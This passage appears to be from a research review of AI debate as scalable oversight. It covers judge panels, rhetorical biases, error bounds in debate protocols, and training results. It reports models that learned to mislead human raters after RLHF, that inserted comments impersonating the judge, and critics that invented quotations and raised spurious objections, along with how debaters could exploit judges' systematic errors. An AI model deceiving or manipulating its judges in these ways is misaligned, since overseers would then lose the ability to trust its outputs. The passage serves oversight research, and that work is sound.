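Even after a debate, these judges were still often wrong. In the main group, people who started with the wrong general belief were right only 44% of the time. Weaker AI models that had read no debate were right about 80% of the time on the same kind of question. Debate is meant for cases where people can't trust a model's direct answer. The experiment gives some evidence that it helps them there, but a single judge's verdict would still be a noisy basis for training. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts verify them.

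### Voting or talking it over

A panel might make those verdicts more reliable. To test this, after the experiments above, Carro and colleagues grouped the verdicts of 216 participants into 72 panels of three people who had read the same debate. The members of a panel never met, and they didn't know their verdicts would count as votes.

| Method | Groups right before the debate | Groups right after it |
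|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 31 of 72 (43.1%) | 45 of 72 (62.5%) |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 33 of 72 (45.8%) | 47 of 72 (65.3%) |

Both gains are significant (p = 0.028), but the verdicts come from the same people, so the gains are not new evidence that debate works. Individuals in these groups gained 13 points on average, while the groups gained 19. Majority voting alone can produce that difference. When people are right about half the time and judge independently, each point of individual accuracy adds about 1.5 points to the accuracy of a majority of three. Voting also magnifies errors when most people are wrong, which is why the groups did so badly before the debate.

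Weighting by confidence gave the right answer in two more groups than a simple majority, both before and after the debate. With 72 groups, the 95% interval around the weighted vote's final accuracy runs from about 54% to 76%, so the experiment doesn't show that confidence weighting is better.

Weighting verdicts by confidence may help after a debate. In the main debate group and the human discussion groups, people who reported confidence of at least 75 out of 100 were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for everyone. Weighting by confidence would be riskier after a consultancy, which raised confidence without raising accuracy.

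Discussion did not make the judges more accurate. After the 127 people in the second row of the earlier table had given their verdicts on the debate, they talked in small groups for three to ten minutes, with a neutral coordinator encouraging everyone to take part. Accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, as seven people switched from a right answer to a wrong one and six switched the other way. Average confidence still rose from 66 to 71, so a developer who wants to weight votes by confidence should record it before people talk.

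The comparison between voting and discussion isn't quite fair, because the paper scores a group's verdict after a vote but each person's verdict after a discussion. A better test would compare the majority verdict in each discussion group before and after its members talked. But the majorities can't have changed much, because only 13 of the 127 people changed their minds.

In the other discussion group, each person talked with two AI models, one on each side of the question. Participants didn't know whether they were talking to people or machines. Their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

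Voting worked well only in groups where most members had started with the right general belief. After the debate, the simple majority in those groups was right 83.3% of the time, up from 66.7%. In groups where most members shared the wrong one, debate raised accuracy from 19.4% to 41.7%, so they still chose the false statement more often than not. Weighting their votes by confidence raised accuracy only slightly further, to 44.4%.

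### Panels of AI judges

AI judges let researchers test many more panels than they could recruit people for. Earlier results with them were encouraging. In Rahman and colleagues' study, GPT-4o was right 78.5% of the time after debates when it played the part of a person with a given background and set of beliefs, compared with 70.1% for the human judges. Carro and colleagues got mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that just missed significance. These models already knew most of the answers and had little to gain. (All of them are old by now.)

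The researchers instructed AI judges to hold a right or wrong general belief, so that some started out wrong. They then formed panels of three or seven judges in which one belief had a one-judge majority. Half of the panels had a right majority and half a wrong one, which kept average accuracy near 50%. For example, three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 that voted after a debate were right 95.5% of the time if most held the right belief and 12.1% if most held the wrong one.

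Panels of seven were not significantly more accurate than panels of three under any method. With simple voting, panels of seven were right 56.3% of the time and panels of three 53.8%. The researchers fixed the majority in advance and made it wrong half the time, so this result doesn't show that larger panels are useless in general.

Forcing panels to agree was the only method that significantly lowered accuracy. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% before the discussion to 44.0% after it, mostly because of panels that had started with a correct majority. However, the researchers counted panels that failed to agree as wrong. There were about 16 of these among the 386 panels, and the total drop equals 19 panels, so most of it could come from panels that reached no verdict rather than panels that switched to a wrong answer. Both are failures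 for a developer who needs a verdict on every item, but a failure to agree at least shows that the item needs another look.

Discussion moved panels towards the answer most members already held. After the debate, one of the three judges often disagreed with the other two, and then read two sets of arguments for the other answer. When the panel didn't have to agree, judges in the minority changed their answer 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for those in the majority. When it did, the figures were 53.8% and 5.1%. Conforming corrected some mistaken judges, but in panels with a wrong majority it removed the only right answer. A vote would have produced the same outcome in those panels, but the record would have shown that one judge disagreed.

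Carro and colleagues suggest that wrong views may be more persuasive than right ones in panels of identical models. In panels of three, minority judges gave up a right answer 25.8% of the time and a wrong one 17.7% of the time, but the difference was not significant. The judges also had instructions both to hold their assigned view and to revise it if they found strong reasons, so a judge that kept a wrong answer may have been following the first instruction.

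Discussion helped panels made up of different models with different assigned backgrounds. Accuracy in mixed panels of seven rose from 58.3% after the debate to 64.3% after the discussion, while in panels of seven copies of one model it fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. In the mixed panels, judges in the minority gave up wrong answers more often than right ones (27.8% compared with 11.1%).

Different models may know different things, so an argument from another model is more likely to contain something new. But the wrong beliefs also took hold less firmly in the mixed panels, which were more accurate than the others before the debate, so their members may have changed their minds more easily for that reason. The researchers varied the models and the backgrounds together, so it's unclear which mattered. They also didn't test whether a simple vote of a mixed panel would have done as well.

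These judges' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. Judges assigned a correct belief were more confident when their verdicts were right, but those assigned an incorrect belief were more confident when their verdicts were wrong. Confidence mostly reflected how well an answer fitted the assigned belief, so weighting verdicts by confidence could strengthen an error that the judges share.

### Rhetoric that sways every judge

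Judges may share weaknesses even if they have no prior opinion about the question. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether a debater could win votes through style. They had AI models debate who was guilty in four detective stories with known solutions. One side accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect, and both could use the same facts from the story. Each of 369 people judged one debate without having read the story, and earned a bonus for naming the culprit.

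In most debates, the researchers had one side use a style that exploits a known bias:

- **Anchoring:** the debater keeps returning to facts from its opening speech, so that the judge sees later evidence through them.
- **Verbosity:** the debater makes the same case at greater length, with an extra supporting reason.
- **Jargon:** the debater uses legal or forensic terms that add nothing to the argument.
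- **Fallacies:** the debater repeatedly uses one kind of faulty reasoning, such as a false dilemma.

They applied each style to the true side in some debates and the false side in others, to separate the style's effect from the effect of being right. Across all the styles, using one moved verdicts towards the side that used it by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for individual styles ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity, but none was significant on its own. Favouring the longer case may not be a bias, since that case contained an additional reason.

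The effect may differ between the first and second speakers. When neither side used a special style, 70.8% of judges chose the side that spoke first. When the first side used one, 66.9% chose it, so the style gave it no visible advantage. When the second side used one, only 49.7% chose the first. The 8.6-point estimate assumes that the styles help both sides equally, but the ordinary debates had just 72 judges, too few to tell whether that's true. The researchers also kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges towards the manipulated side and none away from it. Unscreened manipulations might have had less effect on people.

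Liu and colleagues also report a large advantage for speaking first. Judges were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when the accuser spoke second. But each story always used the same speaking order, and the two in which the culprit's accuser spoke first seem to have been the easiest, so the effect of order can't be separated from the difficulty of the case. Carro and colleagues showed each debate in both orders and found that some small AI judges strongly favoured whichever argument came first. Llama 3.1 was right 83.3% of the time when the true side's argument came first and 42.4% when it came second. Showing each order to half of the panel is an easy precaution.

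In the detective study, judges who gave one of the two highest confidence ratings were right less than half the time, unlike the confident judges of debates about science. People who had judged debates before were no better at resisting the bias, and neither were people who already knew about it. People also had trouble detecting the manipulation, reporting bias in 55% of the manipulated debates and 49% of the ordinary ones.

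Those who correctly identified the manipulated side voted for it less often (48% compared with 63%). Recognising the style may have made them discount the argument. But they answered the question about bias after giving their verdict, so some may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it.

The proposed remedies come from courtrooms and debating competitions. Before giving a verdict, judges could use a checklist to assess how well the evidence supports each side, whether the reasoning is valid and whether each side has answered the other's objections. Liu and colleagues did not test such a checklist, but they found that judges who cited physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. This suggests that directing judges towards certain kinds of evidence might help. But most of the difference came from one story, in which marks on a carpet pointed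 to the thief. In another story, judges who cited physical evidence did worse than the others.

A style that lowers one judge's accuracy by 8.6 points can lower a panel's accuracy by much more. Suppose each judge would be right 60% of the time after an ordinary debate, but only 51.4% of the time when the side arguing for the false answer uses this style. If the judges' verdicts are otherwise independent, majority votes would have the following accuracy.

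| Number of judges | Ordinary debate | False side uses the style |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 51.4% |
| 5 | 68.3% | 52.6% |
| 9 | 73.3% | 53.4% |
| 25 | 84.6% | 55.6% |

The loss grows from about 9 points for one judge to 16 for a panel of five and 29 for a panel of 25, because the style removes nearly all the benefit of pooling. If the judges were right only 55% of the time without it, the style would push them below 50%. A majority of five would then be right 43% of the time and a majority of nine 41%, so larger panels would be less accurate.

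A panel can correct such an error only if some of its members don't share it. Developers could choose judges with different beliefs and backgrounds, record their verdicts before any discussion, and use questions with known answers to check whether the panel as a whole leans one way. They could also generate several debates about the same question and give each judge a different one. An omission or a misleading phrase in one debate would then affect only one vote. Separate debates would not help if the false side used the same persuasive style in every one.

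## How much human error can a debate protocol tolerate, and does training make it worse?

A debater that knows which questions people get wrong can do more damage than one with a persuasive style, because it can build a case in which the whole verdict depends on one of those questions. Theories of debate therefore have to specify how many human errors a protocol can tolerate and where they can occur.

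### A review too long to carry out

Suppose developers want to know whether a program with 1,024 parts is safe. Ideally, a competent person would answer a question about every part, and a fixed procedure would combine the answers. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) starts from an ideal verifier of this kind. It usually splits a large claim into a tree of smaller ones until the questions at the bottom are simple enough for a person to answer. The full procedure would give a safe result, but it would consult people far too often to be practical.

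Debate covers only the part of the tree that the debaters dispute. If Alice claims that the program is safe and Bob disagrees, Bob names the half of the program that contains the flaw, then the half of that half, and so on. After ten steps a single part remains, and a person answers one question instead of 1,024.

The verdict then depends entirely on that one answer. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, formal analyses of debate have defined what is correct by human judgement, which leaves no room for people to be wrong. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) had asked how gracefully debate fails when a judge departs from the ideal. It also warned that debaters might try to bribe or threaten the judge, which can work if the judge believes them, even if they could never follow through.

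### Random errors and systematic ones

Random errors cancel out if the ideal verifier repeats a question often enough. But repetition doesn't help if people systematically misread a certain kind of code, so the verifier would have to reach its conclusion through other questions. In a debate, the debaters choose the path through the tree, and one of them may want to steer it to the question that people get wrong.

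If people systematically misjudge 1% of questions, they would wrongly consider about ten parts of a safe 1,024-part program dangerous. A dishonest Bob has to find only one of the ten and lead the debate there. If Alice is dishonest and wrote the program, she can hide a real flaw in a part that people will wrongly consider safe. People who are right on 99% of questions could therefore give the wrong verdict in nearly every debate.

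### Letting one debater replace some answers

Irving's proposed repair gives Bob a limited right to overrule the human:

1. Developers assume that people are wrong on at most a small share, ε, of the questions in some distribution, μ. They don't need to know which questions these are.
2. Bob chooses a rule that marks certain questions.
3. The rule may mark at most a share ε of the questions in μ.
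4. When the debate reaches a marked question, Bob can replace the human's answer with any other.

If the assumption holds, Bob can mark exactly the questions people get wrong and correct the answers, so Alice can't win with a false claim by exploiting human error. But Bob can also mark questions people get right and replace those answers with false ones. Irving concludes that if both debaters have unlimited computing power and play as well as possible, Alice wins only when some argument for the claim survives errors in any share ε of the answers.

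Many true claims have no such argument. Suppose ε is 1% and μ covers only the 1,024 questions about the program. Alice can't establish that every part is safe, because Bob needs to replace only one answer. But if 97% of the parts are safe, Alice can establish that at least 95% are, because Bob can change only about ten answers, which lowers the figure to 96%. The repair works better for claims that rest on many pieces of evidence of similar weight. A claim that depends on one crucial fact can't be established, even if people judge that fact correctly.

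The choice of μ matters just as much. It could be the natural distribution, meaning the questions people ordinarily receive, or the induced distribution, meaning the questions trained debaters bring to them. Irving warns that the two could be very different, because debaters might steer towards strange questions that make up a tiny fraction of ordinary ones. People who are wrong on 1% of ordinary questions could then be wrong on most of the questions debaters bring them.

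If developers measure Bob's allowance against ordinary questions, Bob may be able to mark every question in that strange region, but then no argument that relies on those questions can win, whether true or false. Developers could instead measure the allowance against the induced distribution, which they can always observe, but they would then have to assume that people are rarely wrong on questions that debaters picked in order to win.

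Bob's rule also needs a practical form, since a list of every marked question would be impossibly long. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, just after the debaters receive the main question. Developers ask Cliff whether to reject the human's answer to a given question, and reset the copy after each reply so that no reply can depend on another. They first check on a random sample from μ that Cliff doesn't reject too often. Alice and Bob then debate, and Bob can replace an answer only where Cliff rejects it. The weakness is that Cliff must work out in advance which questions will matter. Irving would prefer to construct Cliff's choices gradually during the debate, but does not yet know how, partly because different branches of the tree can contain overlapping questions.

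### Setting the error bound

In a comment on the proposal, the cryptographer Wei Dai asked how anyone would choose ε. Irving wants assumptions about people that experiments can verify, but many of the questions developers most want to ask have no known answers to check against.

Wei Dai also offered a pessimistic analogy in which the human is replaced by an oracle that correctly answers whether any given computer program will eventually stop. Alice and Bob debate whether one program stops. The oracle's answers that bear on this program are a minute fraction of all its possible answers, so Bob can replace them all. Unless Alice can prove the claim without the oracle, she will struggle to win even when it is true. The same could happen in the safety review if μ covered all the questions that people might receive about any program, since 1,024 questions would be a negligible share of them.

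Irving's reply suggested two ways to choose ε but did not address the analogy. Where teams of experts with more time can give better answers, developers can use those answers to estimate how often people are wrong. This requires knowing μ, which Irving describes as hard, and it won't reveal mistakes that the experts share. The other approach is to raise ε until the protocol starts to prevent useful work, then lower it a little.

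Irving admits that the second approach "isn't amazing". It sets ε to the highest value that still allows useful work, rather than to the rate at which people err. If people are wrong on 3% of questions but useful work stops once ε exceeds 1%, developers will run the protocol at 1% and its central assumption will be false.

Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, objected that human error needs a much richer theory than this. Some causes produce mostly random mistakes, but manipulation can push them in a particular direction. An error bound measured on rested people answering neutral questions might not hold for people whom a debater is trying to mislead.

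### Flaws that nobody can find

Irving's result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. When their computing power is limited, a dishonest debater may present a long argument with a flaw that neither side can locate. The honest debater may be sure that the argument fails somewhere but can't show the human the faulty step. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) changes the opponent's task. One model, the prover, splits a claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each of these a probability and doesn't have to say which is false. The prover then picks one whose probability looks too high or too low, and the debate continues from that claim until it reaches one a person can judge. An estimator that can't find a flaw can still express doubt about every step.

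This works only for stable arguments, where small changes in the probabilities of the parts don't greatly change the conclusion. A chain of 100 independent steps is unstable. If every step is certain, so is the conclusion, but if each step has a probability of 99%, the chance that they all hold is only 37%. To win with a true claim, the prover needs a stable argument for it.

The protocol makes the honest side's work manageable, but it still relies on people to answer the final questions correctly. Their answers determine whose probabilities count as right, so if people systematically misjudge some kind of claim, a successful estimator will learn to predict the misjudgement. Asking small questions doesn't guarantee good answers either. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes experiments from 2020 in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some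 invalid arguments, but their judgements of single steps varied widely and the combined verdicts were unreliable.

The incentives may also fail in practice. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou used reinforcement learning to train language models in this protocol on questions with checkable answers about long texts. They carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions but still report misaligned incentives.

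### Judge hacking and the case for juries

Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) use the term judge hacking for exploiting a judge's mistakes. Carro and colleagues summarise their paper, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*, as showing that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win. The paper argues on theoretical grounds that juries, especially diverse ones, could reduce this risk.

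Suppose each judge systematically misjudges 1% of questions. If three judges' errors are independent, the majority will be wrong on only 0.03% of questions, so a debater has far fewer questions to exploit. A jury would also let developers assume a smaller ε, so Bob could replace fewer answers and more true claims could win.

But if the judges share half of their weak spots, the majority will be wrong on at least 0.5% of questions, which is half of one judge's error rate. That improvement would be worthwhile on randomly chosen questions, but a debater that can steer towards the shared weak spots may lose almost nothing by facing several judges instead of one. Correlation formulas describe how often mistakes coincide on average, so they understate the danger from an opponent who searches for questions where they coincide.

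According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris and colleagues consider it crucial that juries be reliable in the worst case, across all the claims a debater could reach. Carro and colleagues' own panel experiments don't test this, because their debaters argued for assigned statements and couldn't search for statements that judges would get wrong.

Adding good judges may barely improve accuracy. *SLMJury* (2026) formed all ten juries of three from its five best small AI models. The best jury was right 89.61% of the time, only slightly more often than the best single model (89.55%), because the top models shared most of their mistakes. The study suggests that juries of models with very different weaknesses might gain more, but choosing them would require knowing which items each model gets wrong.

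### Bounding the errors in each check

Choosing questions at random prevents the model from choosing them. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, an analysis from September 2026, considers a setting in which one model defends a claim and a person tests the claim with a series of small checks. For example, an organiser might check a conference schedule against fixed records, one randomly chosen requirement at a time. If the schedule has J requirements and violates at least one, each correctly done check has at least a 1/J chance of exposing a violation, however well the model argues. The person accepts the claim once enough checks have passed, and rejects it if one fails or time runs out.

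For every check, the guarantee needs a limit on how often the check passes a false claim when done properly, and a limit on how often the person does it wrongly. Suppose a proper check exposes a false claim half the time, and the person makes a mistake in 5% of checks. Even if every mistake lets a false claim through, a false claim passes each check at most 55% of the time.

| Checks required | Chance of accepting a false claim | Chance of accepting a true claim |
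|---|---|---|
| 1 | at most 55% | at least 95% |
| 5 | at most 5% | at least 77% |
| 10 | at most 0.3% | at least 60% |

(The last column assumes that the model always answers adequately when the claim is true.) More checks keep out more false claims, but each one gives the person another chance to reject a true claim. If total effort is fixed, more checks also leave less attention for each, which could raise the error rate per check.

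These bounds demand more of people than Irving's does. Irving's allows people to be wrong every time on a small set of questions, whereas here the limit has to hold for every check, whatever has happened earlier in the conversation. The paper assumes these limits, which have to be justified for each application. AI models did the checking in its simulations, so the results don't show how reliable people are. A schedule comes with a list of requirements to sample from, but many outputs don't, such as an essay that misleads by its choice of facts.

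### When approval becomes the reward

All of this theory is about what debaters could do if they knew people's weaknesses. Training can teach a model what those weaknesses are, even if nobody intends it.

Suppose raters read a model's explanations and approve 90% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. If 60% of its answers are right, raters approve 70% of them overall. Getting 70% of its answers right would raise approval to 75%. If the model instead learned to write explanations that got 60% of its wrong answers approved, approval would rise to 78% with no gain in accuracy. Training on these verdicts would therefore reward the more persuasive explanations more than the improved accuracy. Blind verdicts would not reward a more persuasive explanation, because raters would never see it, but the model could still learn to give answers that merely look right.

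Wen, Zhong and colleagues found this effect with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). People had 3 to 10 minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long text or its solution to a programming task. After RLHF, the model was better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points for the questions and 18.3 for the programs. On the questions, the model had learned to select or invent supporting evidence. In programming, it produced faulty code that passed the tests people wrote for it.

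Later work finds the same problem when AI models do the judging. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) examines training in which a model judges answers it is shown, without a reference answer, and learns from its own verdicts. Zhou shows that these verdicts don't track correctness, as the training assumes they do, and that the model's answers become more convincing without becoming more correct.

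### Training with an opponent

Debate might reduce this problem by rewarding a second model for exposing flaws in the first model's answer that judges would otherwise miss. A 2023 attempt to train debaters did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first success, on questions about stories where each question had two possible answers.

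*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, provides the strongest evidence that debate can reduce exploitation. RLAIF is reinforcement learning in which an AI supplies the verdicts. The researchers trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. In the baseline, the judge read a solution and voted eight times on whether the final answer was right, and the model's reward was the share of favourable votes. In the debate version, the model also played a critic, which read the solution and wrote a short objection before the judge voted. The critic's reward was the share of votes against the solution. The researchers had the right answers but used them only to measure the results.

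Without a critic, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and held up as training continued, and the judge's verdicts tracked the truth for much longer than in the baseline. Training directly on the right answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and that result. The two-point difference between the debate and baseline peaks is modest, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their statistics overstate its certainty because they treated several attempts at the same question as independent.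 The stability matters more in practice, because developers without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so wouldn't know when to stop training the baseline.

Keeping the critic honest was harder. In early runs with no word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length, which the judge favoured. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to hack the judge unless developers restrict them. Even with the word limits, a critic told to confirm correct solutions stopped doing so as training went on, because it got more reward for attacking them.

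They then weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. Critics now invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem, and they easily swayed the judge. Letting the solver reply to the critic brought accuracy close to what the stronger judge had achieved without a reply. A rebuttal can therefore partly make up for a weaker judge, although the solver's replies also became more aggressive.

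Two of their smaller experiments also bear on human feedback. In one, the judge chose the better of two solutions, as raters do in most RLHF. The model learned to exploit these comparisons faster than verdicts on single solutions, because the judge's preferences depended on more than correctness. The other experiment used the answer key to train only the critic. The critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, but it made slow progress when its reward depended on getting the judge to reach the right verdict, so a model that can identify correct solutions may still have trouble convincing a judge.

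Kenton and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) that had less reassuring results. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and exploitation of the judge grew worse during training. Kenton and colleagues note that the model in that experiment could already solve most of the problems at the start, which they think is why its reasoning was artificially limited. Their own model still had much to learn about both solving problems and criticising solutions. The studies differ in too many ways to show whether the models' starting abilities caused the different outcomes.

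The solver in Wells and colleagues' study could improve even as the judge got worse, which suggests that some judging errors do less harm in training than others. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* makes this distinction: approving a wrong answer teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. The May 2026 paper measured how good the verdicts of weaker AI judges would be as rewards for programming problems and visual logic puzzles, but it trained no models.

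Debate improved the verdicts in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the share of wrong answers that judges approved was 7 to 10 percentage points lower after a debate than after a consultancy, and judges rejected about as many right answers. In the other two, where the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, judges checked the work much less often once they had a critique to read, and tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of testing them. In an update that added mathematics, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) conclude in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that debate helps only if the judge is above a certain level of ability.

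Training therefore made exploitation clearly worse when a model only had to please a fixed judge, and an opponent reduced it in one of the two studies that trained models on debates about mathematics. All of the 2026 studies used AI judges and tasks with checkable answers. People might be harder to fool with text that impersonates a judge, and easier to fool with a well-told story. On questions of value or open-ended research, where no answer key exists, researchers would also struggle to tell whether the debate was working. (The models in Kenton and colleagues' study are old by now, and stronger models could change the balance between critic and judge in either direction.)

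### Sound research and an overconfident conclusion

Even if debate worked well enough that people approved only correct results, they could still draw the wrong conclusion from those results taken together. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about plans to have AI agents do a growing share of alignment research. The agents' results would feed into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely it is that the next model isn't scheming (pursuing a hidden objective). The paper argues that such an assessment could be compelling and catastrophically wrong even if none of the agents is trying to sabotage it.

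One reason is that evidence from different studies may depend on the same assumption. Suppose three studies each correctly report that their test has a 10% chance of missing a scheming model. If the tests fail independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.1%. But suppose all three assume that models behave the same way in tests as in real use. If there is a 5% chance that this assumption is false, and every test misses the model when it is, the chance that all three miss it is about 5%, or 50 times as high. A reviewer who rightly finds no mistake in any of the studies could still combine them into a badly overconfident assessment.

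Human research has this problem too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect it to be worse with AI agents. Agents that share weights, training data and training methods may make related mistakes, and they may produce so many studies that nobody can trace the connections. Because developers train the agents to win human approval, the remaining mistakes will tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to notice. Some may also be unlike those a human researcher would make.

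In most sciences, later experiments eventually expose such mistakes. Here, developers might discover the mistake only after relying on the assessment to deploy a dangerous model. Bowkis and colleagues therefore want agents that make these judgements reliably the first time. Training directly on human approval can't ensure this, because people can approve wrong answers. They suggest either training agents on easier tasks and relying on what they learn to carry over to harder ones, or improving the reward through scalable oversight. But they doubt that existing protocols such as debate are sufficient. Splitting a safety assessment into small questions can help people judge each piece of evidence, but these protocols have no good way to account for how the uncertainties in those pieces are related.
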